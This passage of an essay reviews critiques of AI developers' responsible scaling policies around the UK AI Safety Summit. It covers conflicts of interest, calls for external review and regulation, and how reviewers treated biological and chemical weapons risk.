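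Anthropic addressed some of these points in later versions of its policy, though it may not have been responding to this review. It set separate thresholds for CBRN weapons, dropped the comparison with other sources of risk, and eventually provided for external review. It did not adopt a numerical limit on risk, and the wording that METR compared in December 2025 still left room for experts to disagree.

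### Who should assess the risk?

In *Figuring on Biggering*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies at University College London, objected to the whole idea of responsible capability scaling. He argued that the people who build AI are not the best placed to assess its risks and may be the worst, because all their incentives encourage them to put off a proper assessment. He compared the situation to that of asbestos, which was banned about 100 years after people began to report its dangers at the end of the nineteenth century.

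Stilgoe credited part of this argument to Rachel Coldicutt, of the consultancy Careful Industries. She was less critical and thought the proposals were a good start, since companies usually wait to see what goes wrong. Stilgoe thought the government's approach served the AI industry and neglected issues such as surveillance, labour rights and misinformation, which he thought were much more important than "imaginary risks from magical technologies". He did not say whether those risks included AI help with biological weapons.

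A reader who takes that danger seriously can still accept his point about incentives, because none of the seven companies had given an outsider the final decision on whether a model was too dangerous.

Stilgoe also argued that a technology's risks depend on how many people use it, citing Facebook's growth from one university to billions of users. He did not apply this argument to biological misuse, but it applies well there. A chatbot's users may never include a would-be attacker if they are a few hundred vetted customers, but very probably will if there are 100 million of them, even if the chatbot's abilities have not changed. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy were based on what a model could do and did not account for how many people could use it.

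The best answer to Stilgoe came from people who agreed that company policies were not enough. Amodei told the summit that these policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. On this view, companies try out thresholds and tests and find out which work, and governments can then turn those into law. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that a published policy also helps outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate and press for better ones. He had advised Anthropic on its autonomy tests, so he was not neutral, but he also said he would have serious reservations about such policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

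Neither was replying to Stilgoe, and under their argument the conflict of interest he described would remain until governments ended it. Mowshowitz thought the policies were a large step forward if they led to good regulation, but could do more harm than good if governments treated them as sufficient. California and the EU later borrowed the idea of published thresholds for their rules, which supports Amodei, but the companies still write the thresholds.

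The critics proposed several ways to bring in outsiders sooner. Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company imposed on the public. For biological weapons, the actuaries would have as little data as anyone else but less reason to be optimistic. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted external auditors to check the results as well as the methods of Anthropic's tests from ASL-3. Stilgoe saw some hope in the planned AI Safety Institute, provided it included a much wider range of perspectives.

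Michelle Donelan, the minister who had requested the answers, chaired the summit's discussion of the policies, which reached a similar conclusion in more polite terms. According to the UK government's summary, the companies were making significant progress, but their policies needed to develop further "in months, not years". The summary describes company policies as "just the baseline" and says that governments still need to set standards and regulate. It also calls for standardised tests from trusted third parties such as the new British and American institutes. The government published these summaries as the summit's chair and not as British policy, so they committed nobody to regulation, but they do show that Donelan did not consider the answers sufficient.

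### What the reviews said about biological weapons

Soares was concerned with AI that escapes human control and did not discuss biological or chemical weapons. This affected which of the nine areas he valued. He called controls on training data "pretty minor", and monitoring for misuse "nice to have" but a doubtful defence against the risks he cared about. Someone worried about biological weapons would value both more highly, because data controls could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model and monitoring could reveal a user who was looking for it. His ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well the companies were dealing with that danger.

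Biological risk did change the ranking in one place. Soares had originally put Microsoft above Google DeepMind, whose answer he thought was full of corporate platitudes. Gray pointed out that Google DeepMind had mentioned that a user might assemble a biological weapon, and he believed Microsoft had not. This persuaded Soares to swap the two. But Gray had overlooked Microsoft's sentence about biosecurity testing, so the change was partly based on a mistake. The new order is still defensible, because Google DeepMind was planning biosecurity tests of its own models and had described a process for applying safeguards.

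Gray also made the most specific biological criticism in any of these reviews. Google DeepMind described using its records of AlphaFold use to measure benefits to researchers. He thought it should have said whether it looked for people working on proteins that could harm others. This is a good question, even though AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does not design new ones. None of the scoring exercises had covered it.

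Mowshowitz read Anthropic's statements about biological weapons as a sign that Claude might already be close to ASL-3 without its safeguards. Anthropic had published no test scores that could confirm this or rule it out. He also criticised Google DeepMind for concentrating entirely on misuse. That complaint was reasonable for someone worried about loss of control, but the focus is a strength when it comes to biological and chemical weapons.

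Summit participants discussed biological and chemical misuse in a session chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, separate from the one on company policies. According to the UK government's summary of Champagne's session, the risks would grow as models became more capable and easier for attackers to obtain. Companies had "started to put some safeguards around their models", but governments needed to complement these with their own action, especially on testing. Participants in another session were particularly concerned about misuse of openly released models. The summary of Donelan's session on company policies doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, so the chairs left no public judgement on whether the companies' answers dealt with them adequately.

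None of these reviewers wrote as a specialist in biology or chemistry. They could judge whether a threshold was clear or a promise was firm, and their criticisms on those points hold up well. Judging whether a company was testing for the right thing takes expertise in those fields. A biosecurity specialist reading OpenAI's answer, for example, would want to know which part of the work GPT-4 had shortened, and whether beginners usually fail at that part.
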